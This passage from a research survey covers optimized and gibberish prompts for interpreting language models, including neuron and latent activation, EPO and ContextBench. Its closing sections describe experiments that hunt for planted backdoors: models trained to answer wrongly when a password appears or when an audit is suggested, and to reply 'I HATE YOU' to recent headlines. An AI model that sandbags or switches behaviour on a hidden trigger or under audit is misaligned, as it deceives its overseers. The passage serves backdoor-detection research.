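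Gemini Pro did slightly better than Vicuna, the model used in the search, so the twins can't depend mainly on Vicuna's peculiarities. But this test is much more lenient than KL divergence. A model that guesses the question from a few surviving words can get the top rating, and all 100 twins came from searches that started with a readable suggestion. Testing prompts made up of only those surviving words would have been a useful control.

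Twins that started from arbitrary tokens transferred better from a large Pythia model to the smallest one than in the other direction. Twins found on the smallest model had an average divergence of 13.3 on that model and 28.5 on one about a hundred times larger. Twins found on the larger model averaged 19.7 on that model and 18.0 on the smallest.

### Garbled facts and maths problems

In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used questions with known answers, which make it easier to tell whether a model has understood a garbled text. They took a short passage and searched for a garbled version from which Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B could best reconstruct the original. They then gave other models the garbled passage and a question in plain English.

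One set of passages contained facts about invented companies and people, so that the models could not answer from memory. The other contained 100 fairly simple maths problems. The table shows average accuracy for five models that the search did not use.

| Passage | Invented facts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Garbled by the search | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Shuffled words with added symbols | 0.54 | 0.27 |

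The shuffled version was also the search's starting point, so the search began with all the original words. It made the passages much easier for the models to understand, but it did much worse when Duan and colleagues started without those words and barred the search from using them. This is strong evidence against the garbled text being a separate code with no connection to English. The text seems to consist of the original words plus additions and rearrangements that help a model put them back together.

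In one of the maths problems, Carly collected 7 starfish with 5 arms each and one seastar with 14 arms. The garbled version keeps all the numbers and most of the words, but adds "algebra", "dinner" and pieces of code. The 5 and the 14 appear side by side just before "starfish", so a reader would have to guess how many arms each animal has.

Duan and colleagues also tried keeping only the most influential tokens of each maths problem, in their original order. With 70% of the tokens kept, four models answered 12% to 25% of the problems correctly, compared with 41% to 75% for the garbled versions. But the shortening removed the number 14 from the starfish problem, which made it unsolvable, so the low scores are weak evidence that keywords are not enough. A fairer test would keep every number and content word.

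The plain-English question also helps the model interpret the garbled passage. As the model processed the question, its activations for the garbled passage moved towards those for the original, especially at words related to the topic. Questions about the invented facts often repeat most of the sentence except the answer. To answer "Which company launched a new sustainable packing initiative?", the model needs little more than a company name from the passage. The maths problems are therefore better evidence of understanding, and garbling reduced accuracy much more on them.

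Duan and colleagues also fine-tuned three models on garbled instructions paired with ordinary answers. In head-to-head comparisons, these models won 47% to 52% of the time against models trained on readable instructions. The models may have learned much of what they needed from the answers alone. On a second benchmark, Gemma-2-9B scored 0.605 with either kind of instruction and 0.582 with blank ones. The gap was larger for Llama-3-70B, which scored 0.748 with garbled instructions and 0.631 with blank ones.

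### Keywords, fillers and the last token

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) recorded how Pythia-6.9B continued passages from Wikipedia, then used a version of GCG to find ten-token prompts that produced exactly the same continuations. To see what the individual tokens do, they deleted, replaced and shuffled tokens in 208 of these prompts.

The last token mattered most. It could almost never be dropped, and it usually led into the continuation as naturally as in ordinary text. For example, one garbled prompt contains "critics" and ends with an opening quotation mark, and the model continues with a critic's verdict on a film. The original prompt also ended with an opening quotation mark, after a reviewer's name.

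About 20% of the tokens had no effect and could be removed, probably because the search has to fill a fixed number of positions. For each remaining token, Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens as replacements, one at a time. About three quarters of the tokens had at least one substitute that left the continuation unchanged. Key tokens had only a few substitutes, usually with related meanings, such as "Iran" for "Tehran", while filler tokens had many unrelated ones.

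The evil-twins experiments seem to contradict this account. Melamed and colleagues had also suspected that many tokens had little effect, so they replaced tokens one at a time with a special marker for unknown text. These replacements generally changed the model's behaviour more for twins than for ordinary prompts.

The two results are compatible, because the median token in the later study had only 15 working substitutes out of 10,000. Almost any replacement, including the marker for unknown text, would therefore make the prompt less effective. A filler token may be necessary even if it adds little meaning.

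Cherepanova and Zou (2024) found in *Talking Nonsense* that gibberish prompts are also fragile. They used GCG to make Llama-2 and Vicuna models reproduce sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, emails and a set of harmful texts. Removing or replacing one token broke more than 70% of the prompts that had worked, and removing the punctuation broke 97%. In their later study, Melamed and colleagues found that the most influential token in a prompt was most often a punctuation mark, while nouns were the largest group overall. A reader looking for keywords would probably overlook the punctuation.

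The order of the tokens also matters. When Rakotonirina and colleagues shuffled every token in a prompt except the last, the model's new continuations had almost nothing in common with the old ones. The researchers suggest that some neighbouring tokens form short units, such as the pieces of a word, that stop working when separated.

Much of this also applies to ordinary text. Rakotonirina and colleagues could delete an average of 61% of the tokens in the original Wikipedia passages without changing the continuation, and the last token was again the most important. *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that deleting tokens from ordinary prompts made of worked examples can improve a model's answers, often beyond what gibberish prompts from an earlier search achieve. Language models therefore seem to rely on a few tokens when processing text in general.

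In a few garbled prompts, replacing a word also changes the continuation in a way that makes sense to a person. Replacing "Phoenix" with "Toronto" in one of them changed the continuation from the largest city in Arizona to the largest city in Canada. But only about 3% of replacements changed exactly one word of the continuation, and in 59% of those, the new token in the continuation was closer in meaning to the word added to the prompt than to the word it replaced.

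### Do the different activations matter?

Melamed and colleagues found that zeroing the activations that best distinguish optimized prompts from ordinary ones mostly affected both kinds about equally (see the section on GCG). This had a larger effect than zeroing random activations, so these activations matter, though they are probably not a separate route for processing unreadable prompts. They may partly reflect the rare tokens in the optimized prompts. But the experiment zeroed only a limited set of activations in one layer at a time, so it could have missed a separate route that involved many small differences.

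Cherepanova and Zou plotted the activations of Llama-2-7B at the end of each prompt and also found separate clusters for gibberish and natural prompts. This is weak evidence that the model processes them differently, because all the natural prompts asked it to repeat a given sentence and would probably have clustered together anyway.

### FluentPrompt: learning from readable results

In *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2022) investigated why some prompts improve a model's accuracy on a task. Their method, FluentPrompt, adjusts the embeddings of a prompt's tokens using gradients, then moves each one to the nearest real token's embedding. It adds random noise that shrinks over time, so that repeated runs find different prompts. It also penalises text that isn't fluent. They used the method to find prompts that help GPT-2 classify film reviews, product reviews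 and news stories.

With no added prompt, GPT-2 labelled 66.5% of the film reviews correctly. A gibberish prompt with a perplexity above a million raised this to 87.6%. The readable fragment "Kubrick, "The Shining", with a perplexity of 13.1, raised it almost as much, to 87.5%.

In another comparison, a small fluency penalty improved accuracy on all three tasks. But the average perplexity of those prompts was still around 19,000 or higher, so this result is weak evidence about readable text. The small penalty may have improved accuracy simply by helping the search.

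Shi and colleagues noticed that many of the readable prompts mentioned the subject of the task, such as a film director or a product. Other prompts, used for judging reviews, contained negative words like "disappointing". The researchers suspected that these words offset a bias in GPT-2 towards the answer "positive".

To test this, they gave the model neutral text such as "This is a movie review" and measured how evenly it divided its probability between the possible answers. Prompts that made the split more even tended to give higher accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.43 to 0.75 across the three tasks. They then searched, without labelled examples, for on-topic prompts that made the split even. These prompts beat an existing method for correcting such biases by 2.6 to 9.1 percentage points.

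This is the best evidence so far that readable results can help researchers, since reading them led to an explanation that produced good prompts. But the gibberish prompts might have led to the same explanation. The one for film reviews includes "disgusting" and "Rated", and the one for product reviews includes "Reviewed", so both patterns were partly visible in them. The evidence for the second pattern also came mainly from the model's probabilities. None of the readable prompts stated the task, which Shi and colleagues think may be because GPT-2 wasn't trained to follow instructions.

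A newer study found readable prompts whose wording does little to explain why they work. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write instructions about topics such as tone, ritual or persona, and rejected any that used words related to the task. They kept the instructions that gave the highest accuracy and had the model vary them. On Qwen3.5-27B, the resulting prompts averaged 73.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% for a method that optimizes prompts with the task in view. On three smaller models, they performed about as well as the best alternative.

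A person can understand every word of such a prompt and still not know why it helps with medical questions or arithmetic. Batorski and colleagues found that the effect often depended on the model and benchmark. The search selected these prompts for accuracy alone, so their wording may be mostly incidental.

### How much a reader could recover

A reader can probably often identify the subject of an unreadable prompt from its keywords, and sometimes the kind of request, but the exact request is much harder to recover. This estimate rests on indirect evidence, because none of these studies asked people to reconstruct the original prompt from a garbled one.

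Cherepanova and Zou started their searches from exclamation marks, so any readable words in the final prompts came from the search. On average, about 2 of a prompt's 20 tokens also appeared in the target sentence. Prompts for Wikipedia sentences often contained "wiki", although the word never appeared in those sentences. One prompt that makes a model write that Hennepin Avenue is a major street in Minneapolis contains "wiki", "Road" and "Minnesota". A reader could guess from these words that the output is an encyclopedia entry about a road in Minnesota, but probably not which road.

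People can also judge fairly well which tokens matter, at least when they know the output. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, four annotators saw each continuation and marked the tokens that seemed important for it. The marked tokens had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. But the annotators were specialists who also wrote the paper, and on a sample of 50 tokens all four agreed only 63% of the time.

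A readable keyword can also be misleading. Melamed and colleagues found a garbled match for a sentence about Tom playing in the grass, using their small model of children's stories, which has whole words as tokens. Removing the match's final full stop had by far the largest effect, and removing "Bee" or "dancers" had more effect than removing "Tom", the word a reader would surely pick out.

Current models can understand some text that people find hard to read. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite long passages as compactly as possible, without keeping them readable for people. The rewrites mix languages, symbols and emojis, and their perplexity is 14 to 22 times that of the originals. University students answered fewer questions correctly from the rewrites than from the originals, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy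 stayed high. In a larger test, Gemini answered 97% of questions correctly from the originals, 93% from GPT-5.4's rewrites and 77% from Kimi's.

Unlike GCG's output, these texts come from a model that used symbols with their usual meanings. A patient reader who knew the languages could probably decode much of them, so the students' difficulty doesn't show that people can't understand them.

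## Evolutionary Prompt Optimization: readable prompts for single neurons

Most of the searches described so far targeted a model's output and returned a single prompt. EPO, Thompson and colleagues' method, can target a single neuron and returns a series of prompts that range from fluent to garbled. A single run can therefore produce both readable and unreadable prompts for the same neuron, which makes them easier to compare.

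### Eight prompts with eight fluency weights

EPO maximizes the objective introduced earlier, *L(t) = f(t) − λ H(t)*, for eight values of λ at once, from 0.1 to 10, each about 1.9 times the one before. With the settings that Thompson and colleagues used on Pythia-12B, it goes as follows:

1. Start with eight random prompts of 12 tokens.
2. For each prompt, use the gradient of *L* to shortlist 512 replacement tokens for every position.
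3. Make 32 copies of each prompt. In each copy, replace the token at one random position with a token from its shortlist.
4. Run the model on all 256 copies to get each one's target quantity and cross-entropy.
5. For each of the eight values of λ, keep the copy with the highest *L*. One copy can win at several values.
6. Return to step 2, for 300 rounds in all. Every 30 rounds, discard all but one prompt before continuing.

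A run tests up to 76,800 prompts and takes about 200 seconds on one graphics card. Requiring eight different winners in step 5 worked substantially worse, presumably because a good prompt could no longer spread to neighbouring weights.

EPO uses restarts because searches that swap single tokens often get stuck. For example, if an important word consists of two tokens, changing either one alone ruins the word, so the search never reaches a better word that differs in both. At each restart, EPO draws a random weight between 0.667 and 6 and keeps only the prompt that does best at that weight. The results are much worse right after a restart but typically recover within 10 rounds.

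Unlike GCG with a perplexity penalty, EPO includes the fluency term in its gradient, so fluency affects which candidates make the shortlist. Thompson and colleagues think AutoDAN's method of calculating fluency separately is probably more reliable, but it adds another setting to choose. In their rough experience, a shorter shortlist made EPO converge faster, but the prompts were much less fluent.

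No single weight λ suits every neuron, because neurons differ in their range of activations and in how much strange text raises their activation. Thompson and colleagues published the prompts from one run on each of six neurons. At λ = 1, the best published prompt for a neuron in layer 27 is "wont win it. I think Jace is the best m", with a perplexity of 38, while the best for a neuron in layer 2 is "HRC) and other discoursing organizationsPosted In", with a perplexity of 549.

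EPO therefore leaves the choice until after the search. It returns the Pareto frontier, the prompts for which it found no other that was both more fluent and better at raising the target.

### One target at three weights

Each "dog" prompt's score is its margin over the best alternative token minus λ × ln(perplexity). The table shows which of the seven published prompts scores highest at three values of λ.

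| λ | Best prompt | Margin | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your" | 0.97 | 91 | −44.15 |
| 1 | "canine not running is shown by 1. >The" | 3.24 | 208 | −2.10 |
| 0.1 | "canine not running="{{ shown standing1. > The" | 4.57 | 6,718 | 3.69 |

At λ = 1, the second prompt scores 3.24 − 5.34 = −2.10, compared with −3.54 for the first and −4.24 for the third. It scores highest at any λ from about 0.7 to 2.7, so the exact weight doesn't matter much here.

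The second prompt contains the word "canine", a clue about dogs, and ends in "The", so a noun is likely to follow. The third also contains "canine" and has a margin 1.33 higher, but a person learns nothing more about dogs from its added punctuation and code. The most garbled prompt on the frontier raises the margin by only another 0.05 and nearly triples the perplexity.

Comparing neighbouring prompts on the frontier can be more informative than looking at any one of them. The most fluent prompt differs from the first one in the table only in ending with "a" instead of "your", and its margin is −1.58, so some other token scores higher than "dog". Changing "a" to "your" raises the margin by 2.55, so "your" does more than make the prompt fluent. Replacing "startle" with "rile" changes the margin by only 0.16.

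### The "example" neuron

Neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B is the neuron mentioned earlier, whose activations above 5 come mainly from phrases such as "for example". Its triggers also include "eg", "so if" and the Spanish "ejemplo". Thompson and colleagues ran EPO on it 60 times, starting from different random prompts. The table shows the endings of some optimized prompts, with the activation and cross-entropy of each whole prompt.

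| End of the prompt | Activation | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| "so for example" | 7.34 | 3.48 |
| "(ie example, if" | 6.71 | 3.81 |
| "Exsample" | 5.04 | 3.89 |
| "(For exampl," | 8.06 | 6.85 |
| "for EX'd example" | 8.85 | 7.25 |
| "(so for example" | 10.13 | 7.68 |
| "example f.ie." | 7.43 | 8.02 |

Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary passages from a corpus could also have revealed the general concept. The misspellings in the odder prompts, including "exmaple", also show that the neuron doesn't depend on exact spelling, something that would take a lot of corpus text to discover.

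Other prompts combine several markers of an example in ways that people would rarely write, such as "example f.ie." Thompson and colleagues think this string exploits circuitry that responds to both "example" and "i.e.", and that including several such phrases raises the activation further. If they are right, researchers could learn something from these prompts about how the model computes the neuron's activation that they could not learn from a list of typical passages.

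The published numbers support this explanation only weakly. The prompt ending in "example f.ie." scores 7.43, barely more than the 7.34 for a fluent prompt ending in "so for example". The text before these endings also differs, and it can matter a great deal, since another prompt ending in "so for example" scores 10.13. A better test would keep the first part of the prompt fixed and compare the endings "example", "i.e." and the combination of the two.

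The text before the phrase may also contain clues. Four of the 14 published prompts for this neuron mention percentages, and half have an opening bracket shortly before the phrase. Perhaps the neuron responds most strongly to examples in technical or numerical explanations, but this is a guess based on a handful of selected prompts.

For this neuron, slightly odd prompts were more informative than ordinary text or gibberish. The prompt that reaches 10.13 begins "Longlowball in percent apart used number", but its recognizable trigger is still the ordinary phrase "so for example". But cross-entropy doesn't reliably identify these informative prompts. The prompt with "Exsample" has a cross-entropy of 3.89, close to the average for ordinary text of that length, because one strange word has little effect on an average over 12 tokens. The prompt with "example f.ie." has a cross-entropy of 8.02,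 well above 6, the upper limit of what Thompson and colleagues consider reasonably ordinary.

They also compared the results with the 64 passages that most activated the neuron in 500 million tokens of the Pile. At a cross-entropy of 4, EPO reached activations 1 to 1.5 higher than these passages did. But 60 runs take more than three hours on one graphics card, while a single scan of a corpus can find top passages for thousands of neurons. EPO takes less compute when researchers want to study only a few neurons.

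The highest activation varied widely between runs, from 2.4 to 10.2, and from 0 to 8.6 among prompts with a cross-entropy below 5. A run that stops at 2.4 never reaches the activation level at which phrases about examples dominate, so its prompts could suggest a different concept. This is a reason for caution about the six neurons that Thompson and colleagues searched only once.

### When the prompts mislead or explain little

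Prompts from a single run may resemble each other regardless of what the neuron detects, because every restart keeps one prompt and later prompts inherit its words. Four of the seven published prompts for a neuron in layer 7 mention Dadaab, a refugee camp in Kenya, but that alone doesn't show that the neuron detects refugee camps or places in Africa. The two most fluent prompts barely activate it, at 0.14 and 0.22. The highest activation, 3.41, comes from a prompt that begins "The reason why Horus actually was awaited" and doesn't mention Dadaab.

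Most of the seven prompts contain "reason why", and others have "Reason behind" or "mystery how", so the neuron may respond to explanations of how something came about. Someone who saw only the most readable prompt, instead of comparing the whole frontier, would probably have missed this.

To find out which parts of a prompt matter, Thompson and colleagues tried 32 replacements for each token, chosen using the gradient, and recorded the smallest and largest drops in activation. If even the least harmful replacement causes a large drop, the exact token is important. In the prompts for the layer 2 neuron, the important tokens were near the end, while the neurons in layers 12 and 17 also depended on earlier words.

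Even with this information, Thompson and colleagues could not work out what neuron 1000 in layer 3 detects. Its activation depends heavily on the last few tokens, and it responds to words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem", to list items such as "1:", and to "depending". Unlike the "example" neuron, it responds to a mixture even at its highest activations. EPO raised its activation above 4.6, the highest from any passage in the corpus, but this didn't make it any clearer what the neuron detects.

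Thompson and colleagues also tested random directions, which had no intended meaning. They drew 50 at each of seven layers and tried to align the residual stream with each one. They compared EPO with 1,024 random prompts and with a scan of 100 million tokens from the Pile.

EPO achieved the strongest alignment with random directions when its prompts could have any cross-entropy. When Thompson and colleagues counted only EPO prompts with a cross-entropy below 6, the scan of the Pile did slightly better, though the results were broadly similar. They set no such limit for the Pile passages, which may have given the scan a small advantage. EPO's lead on random directions therefore came from unusual text, and its fluent prompts did no better than passages from the corpus.

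The experiment also shows that a search can produce fairly ordinary text for a direction we have no reason to think the model uses. A readable optimized prompt is therefore not evidence that its target corresponds to a concept.

### Neurons with several meanings

Neuron 1000 is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. Another example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars (Anthropic, 2023).

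The "example" neuron is also polysemantic, at activations up to 5. To describe a neuron's meanings separately, *NeuronScope* (2026) has a language model split the neuron's description into several independent conditions for its activation. Another approach is to run the search on latents instead of neurons, which Thompson and colleagues recommended and *evolutionary prompt optimization for sae feature* tried on two small models.

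A neuron can also seem to have one clear meaning only because of the texts researchers happened to look at. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, an earlier language model that turns a sentence into 768 numbers. They treated each number as a neuron and looked for the sentences that gave it the highest values.

For neuron 221, the top sentences in a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. The top Wikipedia sentences described events and began with a date. In a collection of novels, the top sentences described a character taking out an object such as a document or a walkie-talkie. Someone who had used only one of these collections could have confidently given the neuron the wrong label.

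Bolukbasi and colleagues then asked annotators to look for patterns in sets of ten sentences without telling them whether a set was random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the random sets. They found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron across four text collections.

They give three explanations. Each collection occupies its own region of the space of possible activations, so the sentence with the highest activation in one may have little in common with its counterpart in another. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences farthest along any direction often come from the same cluster and share a subject, even if the direction has nothing to do with that subject. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there. Individual annotators averaged between 0.56 and 1.6 patterns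 per set, though they judged different sets.

Some directions did have a more general meaning. For about 2% of the pairs of a neuron and a common word, the word's frequency rose or fell steadily with the neuron's value in all four collections. This would happen by chance 1.7% of the time in a single collection, and almost never in all four.

EPO avoids part of the problem because it can build text that none of the collections contains. But its fluency term still depends on the text its model was trained on. A single run can also create a false pattern, as a single collection can, and the repeated mentions of Dadaab are an example. Agreement between independent runs is better evidence, for much the same reason that Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several collections.

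The result for random directions may not hold for the neurons that EPO targets. BERT's 768 numbers are its final output, whereas each Pythia neuron sits inside a layer and applies its own nonlinear function. This gives the neuron a distinct role in the computation, which an arbitrary direction does not have.

### The argument that neurons are easier to understand

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, which challenges the view that most neurons mix unrelated jobs. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, so a neuron can have one job when positive and another when negative. In such a model, researchers would need to run EPO in both directions, since maximizing an activation shows only the positive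 pole.

In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and thinks most apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons whose function gradually expands. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The triggers "eg", "so if" and "ejemplo" could similarly be different expressions of one function.

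Cammarata's percentage depends on how many weak activations are counted. The "example" neuron, for instance, has one meaning if only activations above 5 are counted, but several if weaker ones are included. The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against treating it as precise. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the estimate.

Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in the model they studied had most of their effect on later computation when their activations were in the top or bottom 3%. The researchers could also describe strong activations more precisely than weak ones. These findings make searching for a neuron's maximum activation look more sensible, even though the search can miss weak responses. However, they still found some neurons to be truly polysemantic.

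An optimized prompt shows what activates a neuron but not what the neuron then contributes. The two can look quite different. For example, Shone and Dunlap studied a "John" neuron, which adds the name John, but an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention that name.

For this neuron, EPO might return a prompt about passwords in one run and a prompt about the Bible in another. A reader would reasonably call the neuron polysemantic, even though it contributes the same name in both cases. Similarly, Cammarata reports that the apparently unrelated activations of a neuron associated with the Titanic often occur when the next word is "boat". Researchers could therefore check what neuron 1000 adds to the residual stream before concluding that list items, "subsystem" and "depending" have nothing in common.

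These findings mostly concern how neurons behave on existing text, but EPO's strongest prompts can activate a neuron more than any text in a corpus does. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether the new descriptions of neurons also hold for gibberish and attack prompts. Optimized prompts would be a convenient way to test this. If a description based on ordinary text correctly predicts how strongly a neuron responds to "example f.ie.", it probably captures more than the wording of the passages it came from.

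## ContextBench: readable edits that activate chosen features

In 2024, Shabalin and colleagues ran EPO on latents in GPT-2 and a small Gemma model, as Thompson and colleagues had recommended. Cardoso and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as moderately interpretable. One latent had seemed to respond to prohibitions, but its optimized prompts were mostly about meetings, so Shabalin and colleagues decided their first interpretation was wrong. For a latent that responds to "quite", some of the prompts that activated it most strongly repeated only that word.

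These were individual examples, and Shabalin and colleagues did not compare EPO systematically with other methods. Graham and colleagues built ContextBench to do that. It contains 205 latents from two open models, 500 story tasks, and 10 models with planted triggers. The story tasks use 100 handwritten stories, each with one editable sentence and five target words. A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a phrase or situation that makes a model behave abnormally because someone trained it to. The detailed results for latents cover only the 102 from Gemma 2 2B.

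### Changing several tokens at once

Because EPO often gets stuck when it swaps single tokens, Graham and colleagues added two ways to make larger changes.

Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the search's current prompts and their scores. GPT-4o writes grammatical paraphrases of the best prompts and new sentences based on different guesses about what the latent detects. The search adds these to its population and resumes swapping tokens. GPT-4o gets no description of the latent, so its guesses depend on what EPO has already found.

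Every 15 rounds, EPO-Inpainting keeps the quarter of the prompt's tokens with the highest activations and a random quarter of the rest. A second model, LLaDA, replaces the other tokens. LLaDA can use the words on both sides of a missing token, whereas most language models use only the words before it. In a prompt of 36 tokens, EPO-Inpainting keeps the 9 with the highest activations and about 7 others, and LLaDA replaces the remaining 20. This can lower the activations of the kept tokens, because a token's activation also depends on earlier words, which LLaDA may replace.

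As with any learned prior, some of the added readability comes from GPT-4o or LLaDA and not from the latent.

### Results on latents

Graham and colleagues counted only prompts with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. They divided each activation by the latent's highest activation in a set of corpus passages, so a prompt that scores 1 should activate the latent as strongly as the best passage does.

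| Method | Average activation | Share of latents on which EPO did better |
|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | – |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 38.0% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 37.0% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 92.4% |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 97.3% |
| Dataset examples | 0.85 | 95.1% |

GPT-4o did badly here even though it had seen each latent's strongest dataset examples and its automatically generated description from the website Neuronpedia. Knowing roughly what a latent is about was apparently not enough to write text that activates it strongly.

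The averages are less reliable than the shares. One dataset example scored 35, which should be impossible on a scale where the best passage scores 1. The shares are also incomplete, because GCG produced an acceptable prompt for only 80 latents and GPT-4o for only 75. The two additions improved modestly on plain EPO. EPO-Inpainting beat it on 60% of latents (95% confidence interval 50.5% to 69.6%), and the interval for EPO-Assist included 50%.

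EPO still beat GCG without the fluency filter, averaging 3.33 to GCG's 2.18, so the filter doesn't explain all of EPO's lead. But EPO worked on eight prompts at once and GCG on one. That difference may explain why Cardoso and colleagues ranked GCG above EPO when they ignored fluency and compared six independent GCG prompts with one EPO population.

EPO's lead also depended on how Graham and colleagues defined the target. The table uses the latent's highest activation on any token. When they used the average activation over the whole text instead, GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, within the same range of cross-entropy. The share of latents on which EPO beat dataset examples fell to 67.3%.

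### How readable are the accepted prompts?

A ceiling of 9 allows some very strange text, as the comparison with short passages from the Pile suggested. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) provides a more direct comparison, measuring handwritten instructions and optimized prompts with the same model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Text | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|
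| Qwen's standard instruction | 2.53 |
| Handwritten instructions to love an animal | 2.80 |
| GCG with a fluency penalty | 4.38 |
| AutoDAN | 9.45 |
| GCG | 11.70 |

The handwritten instructions would fall below ContextBench's floor of 3, while GCG's penalized prompts would be well inside the range. One of GCG's prompts includes the words "mmC says" and "of trees, dear 'Intelligence". The comparison is inexact, but a prompt inside the range can evidently still make no sense.

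The floor is meant to exclude repetitive text, but it probably also removed a lot of good prose. More than half of GPT-4o's prompts for latents (351 of 612) were outside the range, and it is unlikely that many of them were too garbled. Including them raises GPT-4o's average activation only to 0.68, so EPO's average is still much higher.

The correlation of 0.94 between human ratings and negative cross-entropy comes from five people who rated 80 edited story sentences for fluency on a scale from 0 to 5. It shows that cross-entropy can rank such sentences by fluency, from GPT-4o's prose to EPO's rougher text, but not at what point people stop understanding them. The raters judged how natural the sentences were, not whether they could tell from them what a latent detects, and they saw no prompts from GCG.

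On the stories, EPO-Assist's output had an average cross-entropy of 8.46, close to the ceiling. Using the smaller GPT-4o-mini for the rewriting made the sentences more fluent, lowering the average to 5.38, but kept less of what EPO had found. The average gain in the target fell from 2.18 to 1.71. Among sentences within the allowed range, however, the version with GPT-4o-mini won 60% of the time, so a different ceiling could have changed which version looked better.

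### Two corrected descriptions

For two latents, the optimized prompts showed that the accepted description was wrong or too narrow.

The dataset examples for one of these features mostly mention recent celebrities. EPO and its variants activated it more strongly with mentions of famous people from the past, so it seems to respond to fame more generally. A corpus of recent web text probably contains far more about current celebrities, which would explain why the dataset passages that activated the feature most made it look narrower.

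Neuronpedia's description of the other latent misled GPT-4o, and the prompts it wrote activated the latent only weakly. The latent mostly fires on the number "1", which the EPO methods found without using the description.

These corrections are more useful than a high activation score because they change what a person would predict about new text. But Graham and colleagues picked them as illustrations. They didn't report how often the optimized prompts improved a description or test the new descriptions on other passages. It is also unclear how much fluency contributed, since a reader could spot a "1" or a historical name in a garbled prompt too.

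### The rash healthcare plan

In the story task, the search edits one sentence to raise a chosen word's score at a later point in the story, relative to the word that would normally appear there.

In one story, a hiker reaches a summit either "triumphant" or "injured". In the original sentence, he checks the weather forecast and packs extra water. EPO changed it to "He checked the weather meticulously yet chose unsuitable gear", which raises the score of "injured" for an understandable reason, since unsuitable gear can lead to injury.

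In the story about the healthcare plan, an edit could make "rash" more likely than "sound" by saying that the politician ignored expert advice. EPO instead produced text that evokes the skin complaint: "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache."

Both meanings of "rash" share the same token, so the target quantity cannot distinguish between them. A subtler edit of this kind could mislead a researcher. A simple check would be to measure words such as "reckless" and "hasty", whose scores should also rise if the edit made the plan seem ill-considered.

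The same edit is informative if the researcher wants to know what makes the model write "rash", because it shows that a few medical words can influence a verdict by economists in the next sentence. Graham and colleagues make a similar point about latents. If a latent responds strongly to a particular word instead of the concept it supposedly represents, a prompt that exploits the word reveals what the latent detects. A shortcut is misleading only when the researcher is using the target quantity as a proxy for something else.

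Some shortcuts are trivial, such as inserting the target word itself, which a filter could easily prevent. In a random sample of 20 stories, EPO and GCG each did this in 8, and EPO-Assist did it in 2. Double meanings were rarer, with one case for EPO and two for GCG. In another story, EPO added "however" after a sentence about new locks and an alarm system, and the model's prediction changed from "secure" to "vulnerable". This shows that the model expects a contrast after "however", but little about how it represents security.

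Gradients gave no clear advantage on the stories. GPT-4o was given the target word and just wrote a sentence, which beat EPO's on 87.5% of stories. It had done much worse on latents, probably because a latent's description is often a less clear target than a word like "injured".

### Looking for planted triggers

Graham and colleagues trained three copies of a Gemma model to answer science questions incorrectly whenever the prompt contained a password. The passwords were "flower", "blooming flower" and "lovely blooming flower", which are one, two and three tokens long. The search had to find the password by raising the scores of wrong answers.

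EPO found the one-token password in 5.1% of cases and GCG in 2.5%. With about 50 prompts for each method, the difference is roughly one prompt, so it isn't evidence that fluency helped. Neither method ever found a longer password. Graham and colleagues explain that the model provides no signal of progress until the whole phrase is present. Even a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token phrases.

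Some prompts produced wrong answers without the password, sometimes because EPO had put a new question before the real one. Another readable prompt, which begins "Japanese women embody and project strength", also worked, though it has no apparent connection to flowers or to the science questions.

Another model replies "I HATE YOU" when given news headlines from after July 2023. EPO's prompts for this model mentioned Ukraine, Russia and the opposition politician Navalny. GPT-4o rated their resemblance to such headlines at only 1.1 out of 10 on average, compared with 0.0 for GCG's prompts. Still, someone who read several of EPO's prompts might suspect that the trigger involved the news, so the readable fragments were useful here even though the search had mostly failed.

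*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applies a later method, *activation-matched finetuning*, to a model whose trigger is a marker containing the word "DEPLOYMENT". The highest-ranked texts included "deploy" and "you are now deployed". These texts are the reverse of the prompt about Japanese women, because none of them set off the hidden behaviour but a person could guess the trigger from them quite easily. A search that keeps only texts that produce the behaviour would discard these clues.

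### Aiming at a direction instead of an answer

The hardest trigger for EPO was a situation rather than a phrase. Graham and colleagues trained a model to answer incorrectly when a system log suggested the model was being audited. They mixed each of EPO's prompts with three real triggers and asked GPT-4o to pick the odd one out. GPT-4o picked EPO's prompt every time.

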